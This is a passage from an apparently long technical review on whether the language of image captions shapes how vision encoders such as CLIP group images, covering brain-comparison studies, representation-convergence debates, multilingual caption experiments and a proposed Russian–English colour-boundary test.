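*Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison, using objects. Its three networks share the ResNet-50 design but had different amounts of language in their training. MoCo learned from images alone, by matching altered versions of the same picture. A second network, which the paper calls ResNet, learned to assign category labels. The third, CLIP's vision encoder, learned from whole captions.

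Chen and colleagues compared the distances between objects in each network with people's judgements of how closely the objects were related. Agreement was lowest for MoCo, higher for ResNet and highest for CLIP. The pairs that were especially close only in MoCo tended to share simple visual properties, while those especially close only in CLIP were more alike in meaning.

They then compared the networks with activity in a region on the underside of the brain that helps people recognise objects. This part of the study used four sets of brain scans:

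| People | Language | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 26 hearing people | Mandarin | Naming pictures of 95 objects aloud |
| 32 deaf people | Chinese Sign Language | Naming the same pictures in sign |
| 33 hearing people | Mandarin | Judging from grey pictures whether 14 fruits and vegetables are usually red |
| 3 hearing people | English | Watching for artificial images among photographs of 720 objects |

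In all four sets, CLIP explained some of the pattern of brain activity that neither ResNet nor MoCo did. CLIP's captions were in English, but most of the people scanned were not native English speakers. CLIP's advantage therefore probably doesn't depend on its captions dividing things into the same categories as a person's native language. For example, captions in either language can convey that a hammer goes with a hand, even if the two languages divide tools differently. To look for an effect of a particular language, researchers could test whether a CLIP model trained on Chinese captions matches Mandarin speakers' brain activity better than an English one does, and English speakers' brain activity worse.

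Unequal training data could also explain CLIP's advantage. In an earlier study described by Chen and colleagues, Wang and others compared a CLIP-style model with a caption-free one trained on the same 15 million images. The advantage shrank and remained mainly in areas that respond to faces and bodies. Chen and colleagues ran a similar check, comparing versions of CLIP and SimCLR, which learns without captions, that were trained on the same images. CLIP still explained some additional activity in the fruit and vegetable scans and in the three English speakers, but not in either set of naming scans. CLIP was at a disadvantage in this check, since the version trained on the smaller collection recognised 40.4% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 76.2% for the original. The larger collection therefore probably accounts for part of CLIP's advantage, but captions may also need a large collection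 before they have much effect.

To test the role of language more directly, Chen and colleagues scanned 33 stroke patients and measured the condition of the nerve fibres connecting the visual region to the left angular gyrus, an area involved in language. The more damaged these fibres were, the less brain activity resembled CLIP (*r* = 0.41 between fibre condition and CLIP's distinctive contribution) and the more it resembled MoCo (*r* = −0.51). The corresponding fibres on the right side of the brain showed no such pattern. The correlation with CLIP remained when they used the version trained on matched images (*r* = 0.34).

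This is suggestive, but the sample is small and the pictures showed the same 14 fruits and vegetables. Chen and colleagues tested connections to six language areas and found a significant result for one (*p* = 0.020), but they did not correct for the number of tests. A simple correction would raise the *p*-value to 0.12.

The stroke result also bears on whether language's effects on vision are lasting or temporary. If years of speaking had permanently fixed how the visual region represents objects, later damage to a connection should have made little difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that the language areas influence vision while people look at things, or that the visual region reorganised itself after the stroke. The first possibility resembles Lupyan's label feedback. CLIP's vision encoder has no such feedback, so the encoder's resemblance to the brain doesn't mean that captions and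 speech influence vision in the same way.

### Changing only the labels

A cleaner experiment keeps the photographs and the network the same and changes only the words. *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations* (Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan, 2021) did this with 30 ordinary categories, such as "lion" and "banana", grouped into ten broader ones, such as "mammal" and "fruit". Some networks learned only the ordinary labels or only the broad ones, while others learned one set and then the other.

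The table shows how well a simple classifier could recognise the 30 ordinary categories from each network's features, how clearly the features separated those categories, and how closely their similarities matched brain activity.

| Labels in training | Recognition | Separation | Match with brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 87% | 1.73 | 0.496 |
| Broad only | 80% | 1.64 | 0.422 |
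| Ordinary, then broad | 85% | 1.82 | 0.503 |
| Broad, then ordinary | 86% | 1.79 | 0.538 |

The choice of labels affected the features. The network that learned broad labels first was generally the best at recognising noisy and blurred pictures. It also relied more on shape. Ahn and colleagues tested this by giving objects the surface texture of a different category. When the network chose either the shape's category or the texture's, it chose the shape's 59% of the time.

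But the network that had learned to call lions, gazelles and orangutans all "mammal" kept most of the differences between them. Its features allowed 80% recognition of the ordinary categories, and the four networks did not differ by a statistically significant amount in how well they separated categories. Sharing a word didn't merge these animals, perhaps because they look so different. The result fits the simulations by Thériault and colleagues, in which names had little effect on categories that were already easy to distinguish.

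Ahn and colleagues also tried replacing the broad categories with random groups, one of which might contain flutes, lemons and lions. A network trained first on these groups and then on the ordinary labels sometimes did as well as the one trained on real broad categories. So some of the benefit came from learning coarse groups before fine ones, whatever the groups contained. Russian and English encoders could likewise differ because of how many distinctions the captions make overall, rather than where the boundaries fall.

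Labels had a more visible effect on categories in *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (2018). A network trained on narrow labels, such as the names of dog breeds, showed no clear hierarchy in its features. With ordinary labels such as "dog", the features formed three large groups: dogs, other natural things and artificial things. The similarities between features also matched people's similarity judgements much better. Dog breeds look more alike than lions and orangutans do, so a shared label may have had more influence on how the network grouped the dogs.

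Ahn and colleagues also tested networks trained without labels. A full-sized SimCLR network generally recognised altered pictures better than their labelled networks, but it had a more powerful design and had learned from many more images. When both kinds of network had the same design and training images, the ones trained without labels did far worse. SimCLR's training also depended indirectly on words, because it used photographs that people had collected to fit ImageNet's list of named categories.

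### Groupings that vision alone might not suggest

Captions may do more than sharpen existing groupings when the members of a category don't look alike. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) studied individual units inside vision encoders. For each unit, they repeatedly altered random noise to produce an image that activated the unit as strongly as possible, then found the real photographs that activated it most.

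In models trained only on images and labels, units tended to respond to particular objects, shapes or textures. CLIP also had units for more abstract themes, including one that responded to many different scenes connected with music and another that responded to images related to death. Others seemed to correspond to adjectives or prepositions. Training on captions can lead a network to group a concert hall with a guitar even though the two look nothing alike.

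This is the best evidence here that language can create a category, but it has limits. Ghiasi and colleagues identified the themes by looking at the images, and CLIP was trained on different photographs from the other models. A model trained without captions might also have the same information spread across many units. Only comparing encoders trained on the same photographs, with and without captions, could settle this.

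### Do all good encoders end up alike?

Huh and others (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on images, text or other data converge towards a shared representation of the world as they grow. If this is right, the language of the captions should matter less as encoders become more powerful. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) examines the hypothesis in detail.

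The evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, each paired with text. For each pair, Huh and others found the ten most similar pictures according to DINOv2, a vision encoder that learns from images without captions, and the ten most similar texts according to a language model. They then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. Stronger language models shared more neighbours with DINOv2, even though they had not been trained on pictures.

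*Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?* (Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues, 2024) gives further evidence that vision and text encoders can arrange pictures and captions in similar ways without being trained together. The researchers compared DINOv2 with a text encoder on 5,000 photographs and their captions. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two systems' tables of similarities and gives a score of up to 1. The score was 0.72 with the correct captions, 0.46 with a fifth of them shuffled, and 0.01 with all of them shuffled. Starting from a set of known pairs, the researchers could use this similarity to match new captions to pictures. This also worked with text encoders for other languages and CLIP's English-trained vision encoder, which suggests that the shared structure does not depend entirely on English.

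Critics have since questioned how much the networks share. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. When the researchers corrected for this, most of the apparent agreement in overall structure disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that some of the apparent alignment could reflect chance correlations, and calls for more attention to how models use their representations.

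Koepke and colleagues repeated the neighbour test with far more pictures. With 1,024 pictures, DINOv2 and a language model shared about 1.4 of every ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. With 15 million, they shared fewer than 0.1, although chance agreement had also fallen almost to zero. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour in both models may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision encoder's nearest neighbour can be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car, so the two no longer match even though both are reasonable.

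Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions, up to about 100 to 250 words, brought the models closer together, and further detail made little difference. Another of their results fits the conclusion about details less neatly. When they ranked all pairs of ImageNet pictures by similarity, agreement between vision and language models was 51–58% of the agreement between vision models. When they ranked pairs within a single category, where the differences are finest, agreement was 77–85% of that between vision models.

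The comparison between DINOv2 and CLIP's vision encoder is more relevant to the question about captions, because only CLIP learned from text. The two encoders continued to share many neighbours as the collection grew, so caption training doesn't appear to reorganise images completely, even at a fairly fine scale.

In *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) conclude that vision models are converging towards the structure of language. They start from a picture and its caption, find the ten nearest captions, and check whether the original picture is among the ten nearest to any of the pictures that go with those captions. This worked 57.7% of the time, compared with 56.6% when they started with neighbouring pictures and returned through captions. Starting with captions worked better for 530 of 638 pairs of models.

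The conclusion goes well beyond a difference of one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues show with artificial data that the same asymmetry appears when one set of embeddings is simply more tightly packed, as the language embeddings were. They also compared finished models instead of following any model during training, and the difference did not grow with model size. So the result doesn't establish that vision models are moving towards language, let alone towards the categories of any one language.

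Two later tests support different conclusions. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compares 204 pairs of models and finds that they align less as the test requires closer agreement on how similar two items are. Larger vision models align better under a loose standard, but this advantage fades under a strict one.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives stronger support for convergence. For each word or image category, it identifies the direction of change in a model's internal state that most increases the chance of that output. A single rotation approximately maps these directions from one model to another, including directions for words that were not used to find the rotation. When the researchers took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to a vision-language model's internal representation of one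 area of a picture, the model reported a different object in that area. This shows that the correspondence affects models' outputs, but it is approximate, and replacing one object with another is a much larger change than moving the boundary between two shades.

### What convergence leaves open

If encoders trained with and without captions converged strongly, that would show that captions aren't needed to separate dogs from cars, or reds from greens, and switching from English to Russian captions would be unlikely to rearrange such categories. It would not show what happens at a boundary where the languages differ, because the tests average over thousands of varied pictures, few of which lie near one.

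Neighbour tests are especially poor at detecting categorical perception. If one encoder spaced 20 blues equally, and Russian captions led another to make the gap between the tenth and eleventh shades 50% wider, every shade would still have the same two nearest neighbours. A test based on those neighbours would show perfect agreement between the two encoders. Even if the gap became three times as wide, only the tenth and eleventh shades would change neighbours. The agreement that remained after the correction by Gröger and colleagues concerns neighbours, so it is compatible with a shift in distances at the boundary between *goluboy* and *siniy*.

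## What happens when only the language of the captions changes?

No published experiment appears to have trained copies of one encoder on the same photographs with captions by speakers of different languages, then measured the distances between images on either side of a word boundary. Some researchers have changed the caption language but measured which captions a model writes or retrieves, and others have changed the photographs along with the language. The closest experiments change the words and look inside the visual part of a network, but they use small networks with artificial languages or very simple inputs.

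### Training a captioner on one language's captions

Ye and colleagues took eight copies of GIT, a model that could already caption images, and trained them further on 1,800 photographs from Crossmodal-3600. Seven copies each received captions from a different language, and the eighth received an equal mixture. All the captions were English translations. Each copy then described 1,800 other photographs, and the researchers compared its output with eight matching sets of reference captions, making 64 evaluations. They used SPICE, which scores how closely two captions agree on objects, attributes and relations on a scale from 0 to 1.

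With captions from Google's Vertex service, every copy trained on a single language did best on that language. The copy trained on Japanese-derived captions scored 0.266 on Japanese-derived captions and 0.212 on English ones. On average, the copies scored 0.259 on their own language and 0.225 on the others.

The results with human captions are less tidy. Only the English, Japanese and Korean copies scored highest on their own language, while the other four scored highest on English. But some sets of captions may simply be easier to match than others. It is fairer to keep the test captions the same and compare copies trained on different languages:

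| Language of the test captions | Copy trained on that language | Best copy trained on another language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.254 | 0.182 |
| German | 0.153 | 0.142 |
| French | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| Russian | 0.159 | 0.143 |
| Chinese | 0.124 | 0.130 |
| Japanese | 0.154 | 0.146 |
| Korean | 0.159 | 0.150 |

The copy trained on the test language does best in six of the seven cases, though outside English its lead is at most 0.029. Ye and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs, so some of the smaller leads could be due to chance. They also report results for captions from LLaVA, but those numbers are identical to those for Vertex and so add no evidence.

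A copy can score better on its own language without any change in how it processes images, because only the part of the model that produces words has to change. Suppose Japanese captions mention shirts twice as often as English ones do. A model that already recognises shirts can raise its score on Japanese captions by writing "shirt" more often. Ye and colleagues suggest that multilingual training may give models more diverse ways of perceiving, but they didn't compare GIT's image features after training on different languages, and they leave differences in image understanding to future research. The captions were in English, so the experiment also couldn't test whether a model had learned the difference between *goluboy* (light blue) and *siniy* (dark blue).

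### Native and translated captions for the same photographs

Buettner and Kovashka (2024), in *Quantifying the Gaps Between Translation and Native Perception*, compared German captions written by native speakers with German translations of English captions. They trained copies of mCLIP, a multilingual version of CLIP, on 9,666 photographs, changing only the captions. They then tested how well each copy matched other photographs to native German captions. The score, mean recall, is based on how often the correct match appears in the top one, five or ten results.

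| Captions used for further training | Mean recall |
|---|---|
| None | 24.5 |
| English | 26.9 |
| German, machine translation | 33.4 |
| German, professional translation | 36.8 |
| German, native | 38.4 |

The last two rows are the most informative, because both sets of captions are in competent German. Buettner and Kovashka attribute the 1.6-point gap to differences in how English and German speakers perceive the pictures, but differences in what writers mention would be enough to explain it. The translators worked from the English text without seeing the photographs, so they could only mention what an English writer had mentioned. In these collections, English writers named objects about 50% more often overall, but German writers mentioned tables 37% more often. A model trained on native German captions learns the same habits that appear in the test captions.

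Translation quality matters too. In a follow-up study, *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity*, Buettner, Emmerson and Kovashka (2025) let the translation program write longer outputs, which they say significantly improved its translations. They also changed some training settings. The gap between machine-translated and native German captions fell to 1.4 points, from 5.0 in the first study. For Japanese, the gap was 6.2 points (38.5 versus 44.7).

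The follow-up also used a language model to rewrite the English captions before translation, guided by examples of what German or Japanese speakers had written about similar pictures. A rewrite might add, for instance, the colour of someone's clothes. Adding these captions to the training data raised the German score to 38.8, the same as with native captions, and the Japanese score to 41.2. The comparison isn't quite even, because these copies trained on twice as many captions. But much of the gap evidently depends on what captions mention, which a rewrite in English can change.

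A few of the differences may involve what each language's words cover. Buettner and colleagues found that some Japanese captions described a sandwich with a phrase meaning "bread with meat", and that English writers used "furniture" 4.2 times as often as Japanese writers. But they compared the words only after translating the Japanese captions into English.

Neither study measured how the encoder grouped images. mCLIP replaces CLIP's text encoder with a multilingual one and trains small layers to connect it to CLIP, so matching can improve through changes to the text side alone. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) finds clear differences between 13 languages in how well words pick out the right parts of an image, even though all 13 share the same image encoder.

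### When the photographs change too

Studies that train a CLIP model from scratch can show an effect on the encoder, but they need far more data, and the photographs usually change along with the language of the captions. Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (*Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, 2024) began with 128 million image–text pairs from the web, about a third of which had English captions. Developers usually filter such collections by keeping the pairs that an existing model scores as the best matches, which favours English. Nguyen and colleagues translated all the captions into English before filtering, and most of the pairs they kept were originally in other languages.

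| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Average score over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original captions, filtered | 31.6% | 35.0 |
| The same photographs, with translated captions | 30.4% | 33.1 |
| Translated captions, filtered again | 32.9% | 35.9 |
| First and third sets combined | 33.6% | 36.1 |

Compared with the original captions, the combined set raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.0 percentage points and the average by 1.1 points. With ten times as much training, the gains were 4.2 and 2.1 points.

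The second row helps separate the effects of the photographs and the captions. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the same photographs and only translated their captions, performance fell. Performance rose when they used the translations to choose a new set of pairs, which shared only about two-thirds of its photographs with the old set. The improvement therefore came from including different pairs, and translation helped only by letting more of these pairs through the filter.

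The new photographs probably account for part of the gain. A simple classifier could tell photographs with English captions from those with other captions 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and even an ordinary object such as a stove can look different in the two groups. But each new photograph also came with a new caption, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also can't show whether a second language's categories help, because the model received every new caption in English. The drop in the second row may come from lost distinctions between words, but Nguyen and colleagues suspect translation errors, since web captions are often ungrammatical or mix languages.

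Comparing an English CLIP model with a Chinese or Japanese one has the same weakness. Nguyen and colleagues note that the developers of two large Chinese collections, Wukong and Taisu, searched the web with lists of common Chinese words. Radford and colleagues had also used a list of English terms to gather CLIP's data. If a Chinese model placed bottles closer to jars than an English model did, the cause could be that *ping* (瓶) covers both, or that the containers on Chinese websites look more alike. Testing both models on the same pictures wouldn't show which, because they would still have learned from different pictures.

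The choice of pictures also affects the captions that models write in Japanese. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) sorts captions into "holistic" ones, which emphasise the whole scene, and "analytic" ones, which focus on particular objects. Models writing in Japanese produced a larger share of holistic captions for pictures from Japanese collections than for MS-COCO pictures. On the MS-COCO pictures, GPT-4o's Japanese captions were more holistic than those of VILA-JP, a model trained specifically on Japanese data. Training on Japanese data therefore doesn't reliably produce the holistic style that people associate with Japanese speakers.

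### Small networks in which only the words change

In *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) showed that words can change how a vision network groups pictures. Each computer-generated picture contained one object, which had one of four colours, four sizes and four shapes, giving 64 kinds of object. One network, the sender, described an object in a message of three symbols. A second network, the receiver, used the message to pick out that object from three pictures.

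The researchers first trained senders whose messages mainly conveyed colour, size or shape. They then trained identical receivers to understand these artificial languages, allowing the receivers' vision networks to change. At the start, a receiver's similarities between pictures correlated much more strongly with colour (0.63) than with size (0.10) or shape (0.06). Learning a language that mainly described shape strengthened the influence of shape and weakened that of colour, and a language about size had the corresponding effect. The receivers couldn't discard the other attributes, because they also had to keep recognising all 64 kinds of object.

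These languages differed in which attributes they described, so they are more like captions that emphasize different attributes than captions that divide colours differently. Comparing a language that has one word for both red and yellow with a language that has a word for each would have tested more directly whether captions shape category boundaries.

*How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* does test a boundary. Rosario Tomasello and colleagues built a network that imitates 12 areas of the human brain involved in vision, speech and action. Each area has 625 excitatory and 625 inhibitory cells, and the connections between cells strengthen when they are active together. Henningsen-Schomers, Garagnani and Pulvermüller had earlier used a similar network in *Influence of language on concept formation and perception*. They found that pairing related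 patterns with a word instead of random noise made different concepts more distinct, especially in the deeper areas.

Tomasello and colleagues created 16 networks with different starting values. The networks first learned two shades of blue and two of green, and separately learned the sound patterns of words. The researchers then made two copies of each network. The "English" copy learned one word for both blues, while the "Russian" copy learned a different word for each. As a control, both copies learned a single word for the two greens. The researchers then presented the colours without words and measured how much the networks' patterns of activity differed between the two shades of each colour.

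| Shades and areas compared | Before learning words | English words | Russian words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two blues, visual areas | 7.27 | 7.02 | 7.62 |
| Two greens, visual areas | 7.18 | 6.76 | 6.75 |
| Two blues, ten areas | not given | 7.92 | 11.93 |
| Two greens, ten areas | not given | 7.05 | 7.08 |

The two copies differed for blue but not for green. The largest difference, 7.92 against 11.93, was measured across areas involved in speech as well as vision. Seeing a colour activates its word there, and different words activate different cells, so some of that difference results from the design. The visual areas are a better comparison with an image encoder. There, two words increased the distance between the blues by about 5%, and one word reduced it by about 3%. Sharing a word also raised the average number of visual cells that responded to both blues from 5.5 to 14.2.

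The simulation shows that words can alter a visual distinction that a network has already learned, but it differs from caption training in several ways. Its inputs were preset patterns of active cells rather than photographs, and they covered just two shades of blue, with none in between. Its words were also perfectly consistent. The Russian words carried a full bit of information about the shade, while the English words carried none because the English copy never learned "light blue" or "navy". In the invented captions used earlier, the Russian words carried 0.71 bits and the English words 0.20. Activity in the speech areas can also feed back to the visual areas while the network processes a colour, so Tomasello and colleagues may have measured a temporary influence that CLIP's vision encoder couldn't show.

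### What a decisive experiment would need

STAIR already provides suitable captions in Japanese, and MS-COCO provides them in English. The 7,200 Russian captions in Crossmodal-3600 are probably too few for training, so a test of *goluboy* and *siniy* would require speakers to write new ones. The Russian and English writers should follow the same instructions and describe the same photographs without seeing each other's captions.

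MS-COCO has only about 164,000 photographs, far fewer than the 25.6 million or more in most of the training sets that Nguyen and colleagues compared. Researchers could make up for this by starting with an encoder trained without captions, then training one copy further with Russian captions and another with English captions. This training would have to update the encoder's own layers. CLIP would be a poor starting point because English captions have already shaped it.

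The two sets of captions should be similar in length and name colours equally often, so that colour isn't more prominent in one set than the other. Length is better measured by the number of objects and attributes in each caption, since word counts aren't comparable across languages. Researchers should keep modifiers such as "light" and "dark" in the English captions, because how often English speakers use them is part of the difference between the languages.

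Even carefully matched captions will differ in other ways. To isolate the colour words, researchers could train a third copy of the model on the same Russian captions, but with *goluboy* and *siniy* both replaced by one invented adjective that takes the same grammatical endings. The captions would still reflect the same writers' knowledge and habits. If the original Russian captions widened the gap between the two blues and the altered ones did not, the distinction between the two words would be the cause.

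A fourth copy would continue training on the photographs without captions, using a method that does not alter their colours. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) similarly compares networks trained without language, with labels and with captions, but uses them to predict brain activity. An encoder trained without captions may still learn something about language from writing in pictures. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) investigates this by showing such encoders pictures of words. Researchers should therefore cover any signs and printed text in the photographs.

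Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds, which set the starting values and the order of the data. Even two models trained on the same English captions will differ across seeds, so a difference between the Russian and English models is weak evidence for an effect of language unless it is clearly larger than the differences between models trained on the same language.

The test images could show the same coat, cup or car in 20 shades, from light to dark blue in even steps, with a series of greens as a control. For each encoder, researchers would measure the distances between neighbouring shades and scale them so that their average is 1. The boundary advantage, *B*, is then

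*B* = (average distance near the *goluboy*–*siniy* boundary) − (average distance elsewhere in the series)

and the effect of the caption language is *B*(Russian) − *B*(English). If the values were 0.30 and 0.10, Russian captions would have increased the advantage by 0.20, or a fifth of an average step. The subtraction also deals with the problem of brightness in the human experiments. Some pairs may be further apart because of their brightness, but both encoders see the same pairs. Researchers should take these measurements in every layer of the vision encoder, without using the text encoder.

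A finding of no difference would be informative only if the test could detect one. To check this, researchers could train another copy on Russian captions that name the colour of every blue object. If even that copy showed no advantage at the boundary, the test would be too weak to show whether caption language affects the model's categories.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| *B* is larger with Russian captions, but not when one word replaces both colour words | The words have shaped the encoder's categories |
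| *B* is larger with Russian captions, even when one word replaces both | Something else about the Russian captions is responsible |
| *B* is about the same in Russian and English, and the sensitivity check succeeds | Any effect of ordinary captions on this boundary is too small for the test to detect |

If the first result occurred, a comparison with the caption-free copy would show whether Russian had strengthened the distinction, English had weakened it, or both, as in the simulation by Tomasello and colleagues.

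Russian captions might also improve the encoder's colour distinctions in general. A second test could therefore use a boundary that English marks but Mandarin need not, such as the one between bottles and jars. COCO-CN already provides native Chinese captions for MS-COCO photographs. The English-trained encoder should now show the larger boundary advantage on a series of containers that changes gradually from bottle to jar.

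## Whose categories does a multilingual CLIP model use?

Developers build multilingual CLIP models in two main ways. In distillation, they train a new text encoder to imitate an English one and leave the vision encoder unchanged, so the model groups images exactly as the original English model did. In joint training, they train both encoders together on captions in many languages. Every language can then influence how the model groups images, but English captions usually outnumber those in any other language.

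### Copying an English text encoder

Distillation comes from research on text. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual using Knowledge Distillation*, start with an English encoder, the teacher, and a collection of English sentences with their translations. A second encoder, the student, learns to give both the English sentence and its translation the embedding that the teacher gives the English one. If *T* is the teacher, *S* the student, *s* an English sentence and *t* its translation, the loss for one pair is

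‖*T*(*s*) − *S*(*s*)‖² + ‖*T*(*s*) − *S*(*t*)‖²

The teacher never processes the translation, so nothing in the other language can change the target. Reimers and Gurevych present this as an advantage because the useful properties of the English embeddings carry over to the new languages, but so does the way English groups meanings.

Carlsson, Eisen and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-lingual and Multilingual CLIP*, applied the method to CLIP. They machine-translated about 3.4 million English captions into languages chosen at random from a set of 68, and trained a student to reproduce CLIP's embeddings of the originals. The training used no images. They then paired the student with CLIP's original vision encoder.

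The method became popular because of its results. In one test, the model had to search 1,000 pictures for the one that matched a caption. The original CLIP ranked the right picture in its top ten for 3.1% of Russian captions, and the distilled version did so for 84.5%. The score for English barely changed (90.3% and 90.1%). The test captions were translations from English, so a model that had learned only English distinctions could do well.

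### Why foreign words move towards an English average

Although the vision encoder stays the same, the new text encoder could learn where Russian words divide. Squared error works against this. Suppose that several English phrases all become the same Russian phrase in translation. The student can give the Russian phrase only one embedding, *v*, and has to keep it close to the embeddings of all the English originals, *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on. If original *k* accounts for a share *p*ₖ of the cases, the average loss is

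Σ *p*ₖ ‖*e*ₖ − *v*‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives *v* = Σ *p*ₖ *e*ₖ, so the best embedding for the Russian phrase is the average of the embeddings of its English originals, weighted by how often each original occurs.

Here is an example with invented numbers. When *goluboy* (light blue) appears in the translated captions, the English original was "blue" 70% of the time and "light blue" 30% of the time. When *siniy* (dark blue) appears, the original was "blue" 80% of the time and "dark blue" 20% of the time. The English embeddings all have length 1. "Blue" has a cosine of 0.9 with each of the longer phrases, which have a cosine of 0.8 with each other. The student's best embeddings are then

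*goluboy* = 0.7 "blue" + 0.3 "light blue"

*siniy* = 0.8 "blue" + 0.2 "dark blue"

The dot product of these two is 0.56 + 0.126 + 0.216 + 0.048 = 0.95. Their lengths are about 0.979 and 0.984, so their cosine is 0.95 / (0.979 × 0.984), or about 0.99. "Light blue" and "dark blue" are 37 degrees apart, while *goluboy* and *siniy* are only 9 degrees apart. The English space loses most of the Russian distinction because most of the English originals just used "blue".

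The model might still name the shades correctly. Suppose a photograph of a light blue coat has a cosine of 0.28 with "light blue", 0.25 with "blue" and 0.22 with "dark blue". Its cosines with the Russian words are then about 0.265 for *goluboy* and 0.248 for *siniy*. At CLIP's lowest temperature, 0.01, that small difference gives *goluboy* a probability of 84% in a choice between the two. But the model would be relying on the English contrast between "light" and "dark", so a correct answer in Russian is not evidence that it learned anything from Russian speakers.

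The translation software also affects what the words mean to the student model. It has to translate "a blue coat" as either a *goluboy* coat or a *siniy* one without access to the picture. If it always uses *siniy*, the student model learns that *siniy* covers light blue coats as well.

Averaging does less damage when a foreign word is broader than the English ones. If half the English originals of Chinese *ping* (瓶) use "bottle" and half use "jar", and those two words have a cosine of 0.8, *ping* lands between them with a cosine of about 0.95 to each, which is reasonable for a word that covers both. Distillation can therefore represent a category that combines English ones, but it tends to blur a distinction that English speakers usually leave out.

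Real captions contain other words, so the student averages over whole sentences and can use the context unless the rest of the caption is the same.

Dadas (2023), in *OPI at SemEval 2023 Task 1*, noticed that CLIP favoured the more common meaning of a word, sometimes even when extra context pointed to the rarer one. The task was to choose which of ten pictures fitted a short phrase containing an ambiguous word, such as "andromeda tree". Dadas distilled Italian and Persian text encoders using 10.5 million translated English captions. On their own, these encoders chose correctly 59.7% of the time in Italian and 47.5% in Persian, compared with 68.0% for the original English encoder, although each language had its own test phrases.

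Better translations would not remove the English target. Manea and Libovický (2025), in *Investigating the Effect of Parallel Data in the Cross-Lingual Transfer*, replaced the English text encoder of another image–text model, BridgeTower, and compared several kinds of translated text for training the replacement. The model then judged whether sentences by native speakers of five languages were true of pairs of pictures. Training on authentic translations that resembled captions gave 66.3% accuracy, while machine translations of similar English sentences gave 69.5%. The authentic text did slightly better in Indonesian. Every replacement learned to match the English encoder's internal states, however good the translations were.

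### Training on many languages together

Joint training can avoid this problem because it trains the model to match a Russian caption to its own picture. Three well-known multilingual models use captions in many languages, but in very different proportions.

XLM-R CLIP takes its text encoder from XLM-R, a language model trained on text in 100 languages. Its training dataset, LAION-5B, contains about 2.3 billion image–text pairs in English, 2.2 billion in other languages and 1.2 billion whose language is unknown. The developers trained both encoders on this mixture only for the smaller version. For the larger one, they used a vision encoder already trained on English captions and kept it frozen, so its image embeddings, like those of a distilled model, come from training on English captions.

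English also affected which image-caption pairs entered LAION-5B. Its developers filtered the data by how well each caption matched its image, using CLIP for English captions and a distilled multilingual version for other languages. A Russian caption could have received a lower score if it made a distinction that the distilled model did not represent clearly.

Tschannen and colleagues made 90% of SigLIP 2's training pairs English to balance performance in English and other languages. For *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a mixture in which only 44% of the captions are in English. They trained the image and text encoders from scratch on untranslated web captions.

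Chuang and colleagues also changed how words are used to select the training photographs. The original CLIP used a list of English terms. MetaCLIP 2 has a separate list for each language, drawn from Wikipedia in 329 languages and from WordNet in 31. Separate lists prevent confusion between words that look the same in different languages, such as "mit", which means "with" in German. In every language, the procedure limits common terms so that rare ones make up about 6% of the matches.

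The results in the table are from Chuang and colleagues. ImageNet tests recognition with English labels. The last column shows how often a model ranked a correct caption first for a Crossmodal-3600 photograph, averaged over 36 languages.

| Model | English share of training data | ImageNet | Crossmodal-3600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R CLIP, larger version | about 40% | 77.0% | 60.5% |
| SigLIP 2 | 90% | 83.2% | 59.7% |
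| MetaCLIP 2, English only | 100% | 80.4% | not tested |
| MetaCLIP 2, no English | 0% | 71.4% | 59.9% |
| MetaCLIP 2, all languages, standard training | 44% | 79.5% | 62.6% |
| MetaCLIP 2, all languages, 2.3 times the training | 44% | 81.3% | 64.3% |

SigLIP 2 traded some performance in other languages for better performance in English. mSigLIP, an earlier Google model with a more multilingual mixture, scored 80.6% on ImageNet and 62.8% on Crossmodal-3600. In Tschannen and colleagues' own tests, SigLIP 2 scored 57.5% on Crossmodal-3600.

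Adding other languages to MetaCLIP 2's training data improved its accuracy in English only under certain conditions. When the total amount of training stayed the same, ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.4% to 79.5% because the model received fewer English pairs. When Chuang and colleagues increased the training enough to keep the number of English pairs constant, accuracy rose to 81.3%. A smaller model's accuracy still fell with this extra training, from 79.5% to 78.8%. They conclude that a model needs enough capacity before languages help each other.

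These scores don't show whether the models' categories changed, because the new captions again came with new photographs. On a test of landmark recognition, for the same amount of training, accuracy rose from 52.8% with English pairs to 65.8% with pairs in all languages. The new photographs could explain this gain, because a model that has seen more pictures of temples in Asia, with their names, should recognise more of them, whatever categories its languages use for buildings.

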